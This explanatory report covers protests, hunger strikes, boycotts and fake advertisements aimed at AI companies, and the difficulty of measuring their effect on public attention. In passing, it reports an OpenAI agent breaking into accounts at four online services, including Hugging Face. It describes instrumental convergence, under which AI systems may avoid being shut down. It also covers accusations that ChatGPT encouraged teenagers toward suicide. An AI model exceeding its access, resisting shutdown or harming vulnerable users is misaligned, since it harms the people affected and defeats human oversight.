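# Protests and Fake Advertisements Against AI Companies, and Their Effect on Public Attention to AI Risk

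## What these campaigns are and how they could change public attention

In May 2026 the artist Darren Cullen put up posters in London Underground carriages that looked like advertisements for OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, but accused it of driving teenagers to suicide. Transport for London, which runs the Underground, called them "unauthorized flyposting" and promised to take them down (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Fake OpenAI Ads Appear on Subway*).

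These campaigns began in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT brought AI to a mass public. Since then, activists have marched on AI companies' offices, blocked their doors, gone on hunger strike outside them and urged customers to stop using the companies' products. They usually target the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others. Some campaigners worry about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Others object to present harms, the damage they attribute to systems already in use, such as harm to young users, job losses or surveillance. Researchers need to measure a campaign's effect on these concerns separately, because a poster about teenage suicide could make people warier of chatbots without changing their views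 on human extinction.

### Protest, boycott and subvertising

A protest is a public act or gathering that shows opposition. It may be lawful, like most marches, or unlawful, like blocking an office entrance. Campaigners call it civil disobedience when they break a law openly and without violence, expecting to be arrested. A boycott is a collective refusal to buy or use a product, usually until its maker changes something.

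Subvertising, from "subvert" and "advertising", means making or altering advertisements so that they criticise the company they appear to promote. Subvertisers often flypost their work, which means putting up posters without the site owner's permission, but they can also publish it only online. Flyposting can also be ordinary promotion, such as a band advertising a concert.

In ordinary advocacy advertising, campaigners use official advertising space and their own name. ControlAI, a British group that lobbies on extinction risk, hired a blimp to fly over the 2023 AI Safety Summit, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Badvertising's *We took over Southwark station calling for London to end ads* describes an "official" poster campaign against advertising by polluters, displayed in a Tube station's own advertising frames. Passers-by know at once who is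 behind such ads, whereas with subvertising they first think the ad comes from the company, and the joke depends on their finding out that it doesn't.

A hoax also uses someone else's name, but its maker wants people to keep believing it is real, at least for a while. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, had to explain that a Tube advertisement in which the Conservative Party planned to "cut all homeless people in half by 2025" was an artist's work. Social media users had shared the picture more than 15,000 times, and one commented that a team of people had been paid to produce it.

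### Subvertising before AI

Organised subvertising goes back at least to the 1970s. One of its first groups was Australia's Billboard Utilising Graffitists Against Unhealthy Promotions (BUGA UP). The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Billboard Utilising Graffitists Against Unhealthy Promotions (BUGA UP) campaigns against tobacco* traces the group to a public meeting held by the health educator Simon Chapman and three colleagues in Sydney. Another group from that meeting, MOP UP, used legal channels, and its complaint took almost two years to get the comedian Paul Hogan, who was popular with children, out of cigarette advertisements. Others were less patient. Chapman (2002), in *Agent of change*, recalled someone standing up and telling the room that its letter-writing plans were pathetic.

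BUGA UP's members added or erased letters on tobacco and alcohol billboards so that the slogans turned against the product. According to Deitz's *Cut and Paste*, a history based partly on interviews with members, the first organised "Summer Offensive" targeted several hundred billboards on government property. The group chose these sites because the state paid to treat smokers' diseases while renting advertising space at its railway stations and on its buses to cigarette makers. Police arrested 21 members between 1981 and 1983, and courts convicted 13 of them. The arrests helped the group by bringing it more attention. Arthur Chesterfield-Evans, a doctor in the group, told Deitz that it got "two bites of the cherry", once when people saw the billboard and laughed, and again when the case came to court. Advertisers responded by putting $75,000 worth of space and skills into a campaign against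 vandalism, whose posters went up mainly on sites that tobacco and alcohol companies leased.

Later groups impersonated companies rather than altering their advertisements. In November 2008 the Yes Men, an American duo, and their collaborators handed out a spoof *New York Times* that announced the end of the Iraq war. In 2014 the Peng Collective of Berlin presented a line of fake Google products, all of which gathered more data from their users. Google demanded that the group hand over the parody site's web address, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defended the site as political commentary.

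Bus stops became the favourite site of the next decade because their poster frames open with a simple key. Brandalism, a British network, filled about 600 advertising spaces in Paris before the 2015 climate summit, many with posters that mocked the summit's corporate sponsors. By March 2025, fake Tesla advertisements had appeared on the Tube, which Cullen would also use a year later. They ridiculed the technology billionaire Elon Musk and his company's falling sales (The London Standard, 2025).

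### The main groups

The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. The group demands a worldwide pause in the development of more capable frontier AI until developers know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Members must support the pause, but their concerns may be about extinction, cybersecurity or democracy. PauseAI does not object to using AI, and uses it to translate its website. The group does not permit illegal action, and its protest code of conduct has participants promise to remain nonviolent and obey local and national law.

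Transformer reports that, by PauseAI's account, Stop AI began in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let Stop AI's two founders take illegal direct action. In its proposal, Stop AI asks governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI more intelligent and economically productive than any one human across all domains. It also asks them to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. One of its reasons is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train their successors. The group thinks nobody could stop this process once it started. Stop AI blocks roads and company entrances but rules out violence. In November 2025, it warned the authorities and AI companies about one of its own senior members, who had allegedly renounced nonviolence.

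UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares Stop AI to the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and contrasts it with AI safety advocates' older approach of working from inside, with laboratories and officials. Social scientists would call Stop AI a radical flank, the part of a movement that uses more extreme tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest. A radical flank effect is the rise or fall in support for the moderates that such a group causes. Chapman argued that BUGA UP increased support for moderates. In his account, once people were risking jail over billboards, a total ban on tobacco advertising looked moderate, and health agencies that had hesitated to ask for one did so. Researchers have since tested the idea in experiments.

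Pull the Plug started in Britain at the end of 2025. Its founders were Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The group wants citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people, to make decisions about AI development that bind the government. In Pull The Plug's *March Against The Machines*, the sign-up page for its first big march, it asks the government to pay for these assemblies. The idea comes from climate activism, and Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) lists citizens' assemblies under that group's third standing demand, "Decide Together". Pull the Plug tends to focus on present harms. It has campaigned through marches, including one with PauseAI in February 2026 and one with Extinction Rebellion on 5 December, when hundreds walked through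 central London, as Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Its position on illegal action is less clear than that of PauseAI or Stop AI.

QuitGPT is a lawful American boycott. Its organisers told the whistleblower charity Psst that they started it because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Donald Trump (*Raving Against the Machine*). The campaign surged when OpenAI agreed in late February 2026 to supply the US military's classified networks, hours after talks between the government and OpenAI's rival Anthropic had collapsed. QuitGPT wants OpenAI's executives to stop such donations, and the company to refuse the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. It does not ask for a pause. Farrant (2026) noted in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that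 it recommends Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among the alternatives, so even a very successful boycott could move customers from one frontier developer to another without slowing any of them. The same organisers have since launched *Bleeding the Future*, which asks politicians to refuse money from an election fund that Brockman and other technology investors set up.

Larger American organisations joined the protests in the autumn of 2026. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for a walkout on 20 October, and its partners included a nurses' union, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement. The protest, which KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covered from outside OpenAI's headquarters, demanded both a freeze on AI and regulation by Congress.

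### From an action to political pressure

Most of these campaigns rely on some version of the same causal chain: the media cover an action, people become aware of the issue, concern or salience rises, and companies or lawmakers come under pressure. Each step can fail separately. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes a version in which protests build public awareness and support, volunteers lobby politicians, and governments negotiate a treaty.

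Coverage is the easiest effect to check. A researcher can count the articles that mention an action, compare the number of articles on AI risk with earlier weeks, and see whether the articles explain the campaigners' reasons. PauseAI expects even small protests to get good coverage because the subject is new, and *Go Mobilize*, which compares AI protests with those against genetically modified crops, also found that small AI protests got outsized coverage. *The Wall Street Journal* and *MIT Technology Review* both wrote about a march of around 300 people through London in February 2026. But novelty wears off, and reporters may write about an arrest or a costume without mentioning AI risk.

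Evidence of awareness would be surveys of whether people have heard of a group or a risk, and data on what they search for. Press coverage won't raise awareness if the articles have few readers, or reach only people who already follow AI. Transformer's reporter at the February march expected everyone to be talking about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had dominated the week's headlines, but the marchers the reporter asked had not been following it. Since a week of headlines can miss people who care enough to march, a single article about a protest can miss nearly everybody. A poster in a train reaches passengers without press coverage, though it is hard to count them.

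People can know about an issue without caring about it. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds, as distinct from what they think of it. Agenda setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. A poll that asks whether AI should slow down measures opinion. Asking people to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list, comes closer to measuring salience. Many people may hold an opinion on an issue they rarely think about. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organiser cites a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, then concedes that "clicking a response in a certain framed poll is low-commitment". People may also hear the message and reject it, or dislike the messenger. Deitz faults BUGA UP's members for assuming that the public simply absorbs whatever it reads on a billboard.

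Campaigns against powerful organisations leave evidence such as bills, letters, cancelled subscriptions and changes of company policy. The best evidence is an admission by the target. Deitz reprints a planning document in which the Australian arm of Philip Morris described the country's anti-smoking movement as among the best organised in the world and worried that its methods would spread abroad. AI campaigners mostly have to rely on timing to argue that they had an effect. In August 2025 PauseAI's British chapter published a letter from more than 60 politicians criticising Google DeepMind over its safety commitments, after the company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute early access to one model. A couple of months later the institute got early access to the next one, and *One year of PauseAI UK* presents the two events together. The letter may have helped, but so may the press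 report that prompted it or a decision that Google had already made.

Some campaigners aim to organise people who are already worried about AI rather than to raise concern. PauseAI UK's organisers expect progress in AI to raise concern without them, and see their own task as turning existing worry into organised political force. On that view, a march should be judged by the volunteers and meetings with members of parliament it produces, even if polls don't change. The Stop AI organiser similarly described blockades as a way to show people who are already concerned that they can act. Stop AI's formal plan is more ambitious. It aims to get 3.5% of the population into active peaceful protest, which would be about 12 million people in the United States. The 3.5% threshold comes from research on the overthrow of tyrannical governments.

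### Kinds of evidence, and the missing comparison

A case record is an account of what one campaign did and what followed. It is good evidence of the order of events and of motives, but poor evidence of cause, and its details are often wrong. Deitz dates BUGA UP's first public meeting to October 1979, while Overland's *BUGA UP you've come a long way baby* (2012) gives October 1980. Deitz also calls Chapman a founding member. In *When a leading public health historian claims to know more*, Chapman (2021) insisted that he was never a member, although he had earlier admitted to looking after one billboard, opposite the entrance to News Ltd.

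Campaigners' own totals also need to be read with care. Psst introduced its interview with QuitGPT's organisers by saying the campaign had moved over four million people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. In the interview, the organisers said four and a half million people had joined through social media and a petition, and estimated that they had directly caused about 200,000 cancellations. According to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, the campaign's headline figure combines website signatures, social media shares and app usage data. It could therefore count the same person more than once.

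In an experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read about a blockade, a lawful march or something unrelated, then ask them all the same questions. Because the groups differ only by chance, a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance can be attributed to what they read. The weakness is that experiments don't resemble ordinary life, where people skim half the story on a phone and nobody asks them about it two minutes later.

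A survey records the opinions of a sample of the population at one date, but doesn't by itself show why people hold those opinions. A time series repeats one measurement, such as a monthly poll or a daily count of news articles. It can show a jump after a protest, but several things usually happen in the same week, so the protest may not have caused the jump.

A campaign's effect has to be measured against what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe that counterfactual. For example, nearly 60% of Australian men smoked in the 1960s, and by 2002 fewer than 20% of adults smoked daily. BUGA UP painted graffiti on billboards during this period, but the same decades brought health warnings on packets, advertising bans and mass publicity campaigns. Deitz finds it simplistic to credit the graffiti with the fall in deaths.

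The effect of a campaign on public attention is especially hard to isolate when the subject is AI, because AI is in the news every day and activists choose when to act. QuitGPT's organisers report that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by almost 600% right after the Pentagon deal. But the deal was front-page news, and many users could have deleted the app because of it without ever hearing of a boycott. Measuring the campaign's share would require knowing how many people would have uninstalled the app if QuitGPT hadn't existed. Comparing cities is of limited help, since organisers go where the companies and the worried people already are. PauseAI UK holds its biggest marches in London partly because it has more members there than in any other city. If Londoners turn out to be more anxious about AI than people in Leeds, that anxiety could as easily be a cause of the marches as a result of them.

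## Marches, blockades and hunger strikes from 2023 to 2026

PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023, outside the Brussels office where Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, lobbied the European Union. On 21 October that year, it held rallies in several countries to demand a pause. It wanted governments to hear the demand before they met at the first AI Safety Summit, which was due to open at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November. Members also protested outside the summit. The following May, supporters in 13 countries held similar protests before the next summit, in Seoul.

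Protests in Britain drew very small crowds. One campaigner estimated that about 20 people came to the protest in November 2023 and about 20 to the one in May 2024. Turnout dipped in February 2025, and by that spring PauseAI's British chapter had never drawn 50 people. In June 2025 it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. More than 100 people signed up and about 75 came, although Transformer later put the crowd at a few dozen.

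### London, 28 February 2026

Eight months later the same chapter helped organise a march several times that size. Its partners were Pull the Plug and smaller groups such as Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies. The marchers met at OpenAI's London office on a Saturday and walked through King's Cross past Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, briefly stopping traffic on a main road. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) called the march the largest protest ever held specifically about AI.

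The marchers mainly demanded that the chief executives of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation. The executives could meet this demand with a statement, without halting development. PauseAI pointed out that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already said he would support a pause in principle, and it wanted the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to say the same. It also complained that the British government had promised to make AI safety a priority but had then produced no legislation, "not even a consultation".

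Many of the marchers had come because of concerns other than existential risk. Transformer's reporter heard a lot about data centres and their water use, partly because an environmental group that was running demonstrations against data centres that weekend had backed the march. Three picture-book authors and illustrators were worried about AI copying their work. One speaker, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI. PauseAI's leaders did talk about existential risk, and its organising director warned about autonomous weapons. All 300 people had joined a march whose common message was to slow down, but they can't all be counted as demanding action on human extinction.

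Even the figure of 300 is uncertain. PauseAI announced "more than 300" on the day. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak and also reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500. PauseAI's pages have given both numbers. Both could be right, because 300 is the number of people in the street at the busiest moment and 500 counts everyone who came at any point in the day, including those at the discussion assembly after the march. Comparing marches requires the same kind of count each time, and organisers have an obvious incentive to quote the day's total for the latest march and the peak for the one before.

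PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought people in about equal numbers, which would make PauseAI's share around 150. Registrations give a similar estimate. PauseAI's page, which was separate from Pull the Plug's, had 227 names. If about three-quarters of those who registered turned up, as in June 2025, PauseAI would have brought about 170 people. So the coalition accounts for a good part of the increase from the previous summer, and PauseAI's own following had grown more slowly than one would guess from the photographs.

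### San Francisco and the national walkout

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and most of the American protests of 2026 took place there. In March, QuitGPT protested at OpenAI over its military contract, and a group called Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic. Futurism, a technology news site, reported nearly 200 protesters outside Anthropic, including former technology workers, researchers and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT. They wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to commit publicly to pausing AI development. Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, was a former AI researcher who had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind six months earlier. He told reporters that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could cause human extinction.

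The march on Saturday 11 July took a longer route, from OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026), a photographic report for the local news site Mission Local, shows banners reading "Stop the AI Race", "Pause AI" and "AI is not inevitable". "Hundreds" could mean anything from 200 people to 900, so the July march was probably larger than the one in March, but the range is too wide to calculate a growth rate.

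The "Freeze AI Now" walkout on 20 October was a different kind of protest, with slogans about present harms and corporate power. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched that August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to win federal legislation. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI, with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". An organiser from Stop the AI Race also spoke.

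The San Francisco rally on 20 October drew two dozen people, compared with hundreds in July, but it was on a Tuesday, and activists held rallies in 50 American cities and college campuses that day instead of gathering in one place. If all 50 rallies had been that size, they would have drawn about 1,200 people, four times the peak of the London march. The others may have been larger or smaller, though, since turnout in OpenAI's home city is a poor guide to turnout on a campus in Florida. The number of locations is a better measure of the reach of the organisers' network than of turnout.

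### The protest at Anthropic's stock market debut

Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November 2026, in the largest public offering on record. The company's filing had told investors that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement, and had warned them about the danger of AI to humanity. Critics could therefore quote the filing against the company in a week when the financial press was certain to cover it.

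The day before, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It complained that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The signatories included the AI pioneer Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the Center for AI Safety had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to its newsletter *AISN #86*.

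Some signers were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, emphasised the accelerationists and summed up their charge as Anthropic being disingenuous about safety. A person can think that Anthropic is insincere and still oppose a pause, so the signatures are evidence of how widely people in the field distrusted the company's account of itself, but they can't be counted as support for the protesters' demands.

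More than 100 people came to the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street the next day. Raemon (2026), a participant, wrote in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* that the main demand was for the government to ban recursive self-improvement, or for the companies to stop it voluntarily. He thought Anthropic's staff were badly overconfident about managing it safely, and that the company lobbied for regulation too weak to help. But he also thought that its employees worked hard on safety and felt that critics overgeneralized about them. He planned to follow up with arguments addressed to them.

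As in London, the protesters' motives varied. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that some feared an AI investment bubble and others feared that companies were using models they could not control to do their research. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had publicly resigned from Anthropic in September, joined the protest, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, gave a speech. Campaigners held a parallel protest in New York. Anthropic had already written on its website that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

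By 2:30 p.m. most of the crowd had left. Members of Stop AI were blocking the front doors of Anthropic's headquarters, and police moved in. Pho saw at least four people in handcuffs, including Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter (*S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026). KQED reported "around four" arrests. Officers then formed a wall in front of the entrance while the remaining protesters walked around the building with their signs.

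Both newsrooms put the arrests in their headlines, although only four of the more than 100 protesters were arrested. KQED also explained recursive self-improvement and the demand to ban it. When Hunter photographed a larger and apparently more orderly march in July, the headline was about the size of the crowd. The arrests may have added little to the November coverage, because that protest coincided with the biggest share sale in history, and a lawful rally in the same place that morning might have had nearly as much attention.

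### How a hunger strike puts pressure on a company

A hunger striker damages his own health to make someone else responsible for stopping the damage. Prisoners have used hunger strikes against governments because a state has a duty to keep people in its custody alive. The state has to give in, force-feed the prisoner or answer for his death. A company has no such duty to a protester on the pavement outside, so it can simply wait.

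A hunger strike can only put pressure on a company through other people. Reporters can count the days, and the stakes of their story rise as the strike goes on. Employees pass the striker on their way to work and may start to ask questions inside the company. Onlookers may reason that anybody willing to go hungry must sincerely believe in the danger, and take it more seriously themselves. Elliot Callender, who began a strike outside Anthropic in November 2026, was open about the role of the press. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, quoted him as saying that a strike of 40 days or more would be "bad press for Anthropic".

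When the first hunger strikes began in 2025, some supporters of AI safety doubted they would work. One argued that nobody could coerce an AI company by fasting, and that the strikes were unlikely to draw public attention because AI risk wasn't close to becoming a major public concern and Anthropic wasn't even the best-known AI company. This critic expected the strikers to be noticed mainly by people who already agreed with them. Another thought the strikers were acting out of powerlessness and had no plausible way to turn the fast into a change in policy. Trazzi disagreed. He found the strike empowering, and described a stream of journalists and support from passers-by, including employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony.

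### Three hunger strikes

Reichstadter, 45, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 1 September 2025, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He had fasted for two weeks in 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. On the first day outside Anthropic, he gave the lobby's security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to end the global AI race through international negotiations. He also demanded that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

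Reichstadter did not expect to win all of this. In Futurism's *Defiance AI-o*, he described his aim as "to either stop work, or receive an explanation", and promised to continue until Amodei agreed to see him. The company could easily have granted a meeting. He also appealed to Anthropic's staff with the biblical story of Sodom, in which God agrees to spare the city if it holds ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. The company had made no public reply when The San Francisco Standard visited him in the second week. He ended the fast after 30 days, and Anthropic went on developing its models.

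Trazzi began his strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days after Reichstadter, and in support of him. He asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. This demand was more careful than Reichstadter's because it avoided the objection that a company that stops alone may only give up its place to a competitor. Hassabis could also have agreed to it without changing anything at DeepMind until all the other companies had agreed too.

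Trazzi ended his fast after about a week. He had fainted, and two doctors had advised him to stop. Denys Sheremet, who had come from Amsterdam to fast with him, continued with nutrition advice from Reichstadter over video calls, but stopped before Reichstadter did. Hassabis had not made the promise by the time Trazzi stopped. He later expressed support for a pause in principle, as PauseAI noted in its February press release, which is close to what Trazzi wanted but weaker than a commitment. The remark came after the strike, but nothing else connects them, and Hassabis had plenty of other reasons to be asked about a pause in those months.

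Callender, who is 22, began his strike at Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after its shares started trading. He had already taken part in protests against both Anthropic and OpenAI that year. His basic demand was that Anthropic stop recursive self-improvement, but he published eight conditions and promised to go home if any one of them came true. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) set them out. Four of them were political:

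- Anthropic puts a warning on all its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone".
- Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for an AI treaty between two powers.
- Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the country.

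The other four were reasons to stop without a victory. Callender would leave if his health fell below limits he had set in advance, if he found a better use for his time, if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, or if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours. Such limits make a death less likely, but they also weaken a threat to fast indefinitely, since the company knows that he intends to stop before he dies.

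The warning label is the only item on the list that Anthropic could grant without giving up its business. Callender wanted the label to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources or avoid being shut down, an idea called instrumental convergence. It would also have to mention an incident earlier in 2026 in which an OpenAI agent broke into accounts at four online services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. TechSpot noted that Anthropic had already given investors a similar warning in its prospectus. Callender was therefore asking Anthropic to tell customers much the same thing, which is hard to refuse on grounds of accuracy, even if no company wants such a warning next to its log-in button.

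Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four-day fast, and on Thanksgiving several people sat with Callender at a table laid with empty plates. Callender intended to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic adopted the warning. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that he was on the tenth day of his fast on 2 December.

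### Blockades and the subpoena

Stop AI's members have repeatedly sat or stood in front of the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices until police arrested them. A blockade keeps people from getting to work for an hour or so but doesn't stop OpenAI from training models, and it helps the group mainly through the arrests and what follows them. BUGA UP's members had noticed in Australia in the 1980s that arrests were useful in this way. Someone who pleads not guilty can explain in court why they broke the law, and Stop AI presented its members' trial as a chance to put the risk of human extinction before a jury.

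The case made the news in November 2025, when a man came forward with a subpoena for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was on stage in San Francisco with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The subpoena came from the city's Public Defender's Office, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. It ordered Altman to give evidence and did not accuse him of anything. Defence lawyers routinely serve subpoenas, but because this potential witness was famous and a full theatre was watching, this one got more attention than most of the blockades that had led to the minor criminal case.

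Few people in the movement are prepared to go this far. Pho described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates consider the danger and how open they are to drastic measures. A small number of people are also behind many of the actions, so listing each action separately can make the radical flank look larger than it is. Reichstadter went on hunger strike at Anthropic in 2025 and was handcuffed at its doors in 2026. Trazzi went on a hunger strike and later organised a march.

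### Violence and threats

In late 2025 one of Stop AI's co-founders fell out with the rest of the group. One of its leaders said the co-founder punched him in a dispute over how to run the organisation. The group expelled the co-founder, who disappeared a few days later. Stop AI feared he might attack OpenAI and warned the police and the company, which locked down its San Francisco offices in November.

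No attack followed. The warning, the lockdown and the disappearance are established. The claim about the punch comes from the man who reported being hit, and the claims about the co-founder's intentions come from what other people believed he was planning. The co-founder was still missing in July 2026 and had not responded publicly. One local headline referred to his "death threats" as if they had been proved.

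The episode hurt Stop AI even though the group had acted as it should. *The Atlantic*, *Wired* and *Politico* all wrote about the disappearance or the lockdown, and *Politico* called Stop AI an "unhinged" group at the edge of the AI debate in its headline. This was far more national coverage than a door blockade normally gets, but much of it was about one man's state of mind. It came from the worst week in the group's history, so the amount of coverage is a poor measure of its success.

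In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco before dawn, though nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing it and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The suspect had posted in PauseAI's public chat server, and the group condemned the attack and denied that he had any role in the organisation. The arrest and charges do not establish his guilt, and membership of an open online forum shows little about where a person got the idea. But the case shows why PauseAI and Stop AI both publicly insist on nonviolence, since anyone can join a chat server and newspapers can then truthfully report the connection.

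Nobody can tell from the news reports alone whether the attack had a radical flank effect, because Altman was already one of the most discussed businessmen in the world and the attack came only weeks after OpenAI's dispute over military work.

### Growth in numbers, demands and coverage

PauseAI UK's organisers believe that the number of people at their protests has doubled about every seven months. That rate fits a rise from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026. If only PauseAI's half of the London march counts, the rise is about sevenfold and the doubling time is a little over nine months. Over three years, a crowd of 150 would grow to about 5,300 if it doubled every seven months, and to about 2,200 if it doubled every nine and a quarter months.

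Both calculations depend heavily on a single march. We have only a handful of earlier protests to compare it with, and the low turnout of February 2025 doesn't fit a smooth curve. That turnout also contradicts what PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said in the press release for the London march: "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last". Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion's march through London on 5 December 2026 could have tested the calculations. Growth at the seven-month rate would have turned February's 300 marchers into about 750, but reporters wrote only that "hundreds" marched, and the organisers were different.

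In San Francisco, reported turnouts for 2026 went from nearly 200 to "hundreds", then to about two dozen and back to just over 100. They don't form a trend, because different groups called the protests for different reasons, and the last two fell on working days. Still, protests that used to draw 20 people were drawing 100 or more by 2026, and they had become much more frequent. They remained very small compared with protests for other causes. Transformer's reporter called the London numbers tiny beside the city's recent mass protests.

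The protesters' demands have changed more clearly than their numbers. In 2023 PauseAI asked governments for a worldwide pause. By September 2025 Trazzi was asking one chief executive for a conditional promise, and the London marchers asked for something similar five months later. In November 2026 the crowd outside Anthropic wanted a ban specifically on recursive self-improvement. This seems more like a response to events than the result of a plan, since the companies had begun to describe self-improving AI as near. Meanwhile Pull the Plug and Irreplaceable brought in people whose main concerns were jobs, children, art and water, so as the coalition grew, its size became a weaker measure of support for any one demand.

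Coverage also grew, although counting articles can exaggerate it. On 27 November 2026 at least three technology sites published articles about Callender. Davis found the story in Ferreira's article, published earlier that day on Tom's Hardware, and took much of his reporting from Callender's own posts on X. Ferreira and TechSpot both reported that Callender was on the third day of his strike, when he was on the fifth. Three articles gave the strike more publicity than one would have, but they don't show that three newsrooms independently decided it mattered.

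Nobody measured public opinion before and after these events. The protests of autumn 2026 followed Coxon's resignation and the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's warnings to its investors came out that same autumn. Any of these may have drawn people to the marches, so the record of events can't show how much public attention to AI risk the protests themselves created.

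## Fake advertisements and satire aimed at AI companies

A single artist can make a fake advertisement, while a march takes many people. In May 2026, Cullen put up posters in Tube carriages. They copied OpenAI's plain style, with white text on a black background and the company's logo next to the word "ChatGPT". The first line read, "Yes, we built a machine that tells teenagers to kill themselves", and the next added that it might also help them with their homework. The posters also had a QR code to scan for more information.

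The text is written like a corporate apology, in which a company admits a fault and then reminds customers what they like about the product, but here the benefit is absurdly small compared with the fault.

The QR code led to Wikipedia's entry on deaths linked to chatbots, according to International Business Times UK's *Yes, We Built a Machine That Tells Teenagers to Kill Themselves*. Passengers could therefore check the accusation against court cases described on a page Cullen didn't control. By Harrison Dupré's count, lawsuits and press reports have linked ChatGPT to more than 20 deaths, including several teenagers' suicides. The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in 2025. PolitiFact recounts that he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with subjects such as geometry and chemistry, which matches the poster's line about homework,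 and only later confided in it. His family is suing OpenAI for wrongful death. OpenAI has expressed sorrow and has retired GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the alleged cases, but it argues in court that Raine's death resulted from his misuse of the product.

Cullen studied advertising at Leeds College of Art before he turned against the industry. On his website, Spelling Mistakes Cost Lives, he objects especially to the psychological techniques that advertisers use on children. His earlier work includes a mock army recruitment booklet and short films about the Ministry of Defence's toy range. He meant the ChatGPT posters to warn about putting the chatbot into schools.

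Cullen posted his photographs on X on 21 May, the day after the Education World Forum closed. The forum, an annual meeting of education ministers in London, ran from 17 to 20 May (Cambridge University Press, *Education World Forum 2026*), and more than 150 ministers had registered (Olugbile, *Education World Forum 2026*). On the last day, OpenAI (2026) announced there that Singapore was joining its Education for Countries programme. The timing suited the message, but delegates could have seen the posters during the meeting only if Cullen put them up before the forum ended, and the press reports don't say when he did.

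Neither Harrison Dupré nor International Business Times UK gives the number of posters, though both refer to more than one and the latter reports that they appeared "across the Underground network". Cullen also offered the image files as free downloads, so other people could have put up more. Transport for London promised to remove the posters, but neither article reports when it did so or how many people saw the photographs online.

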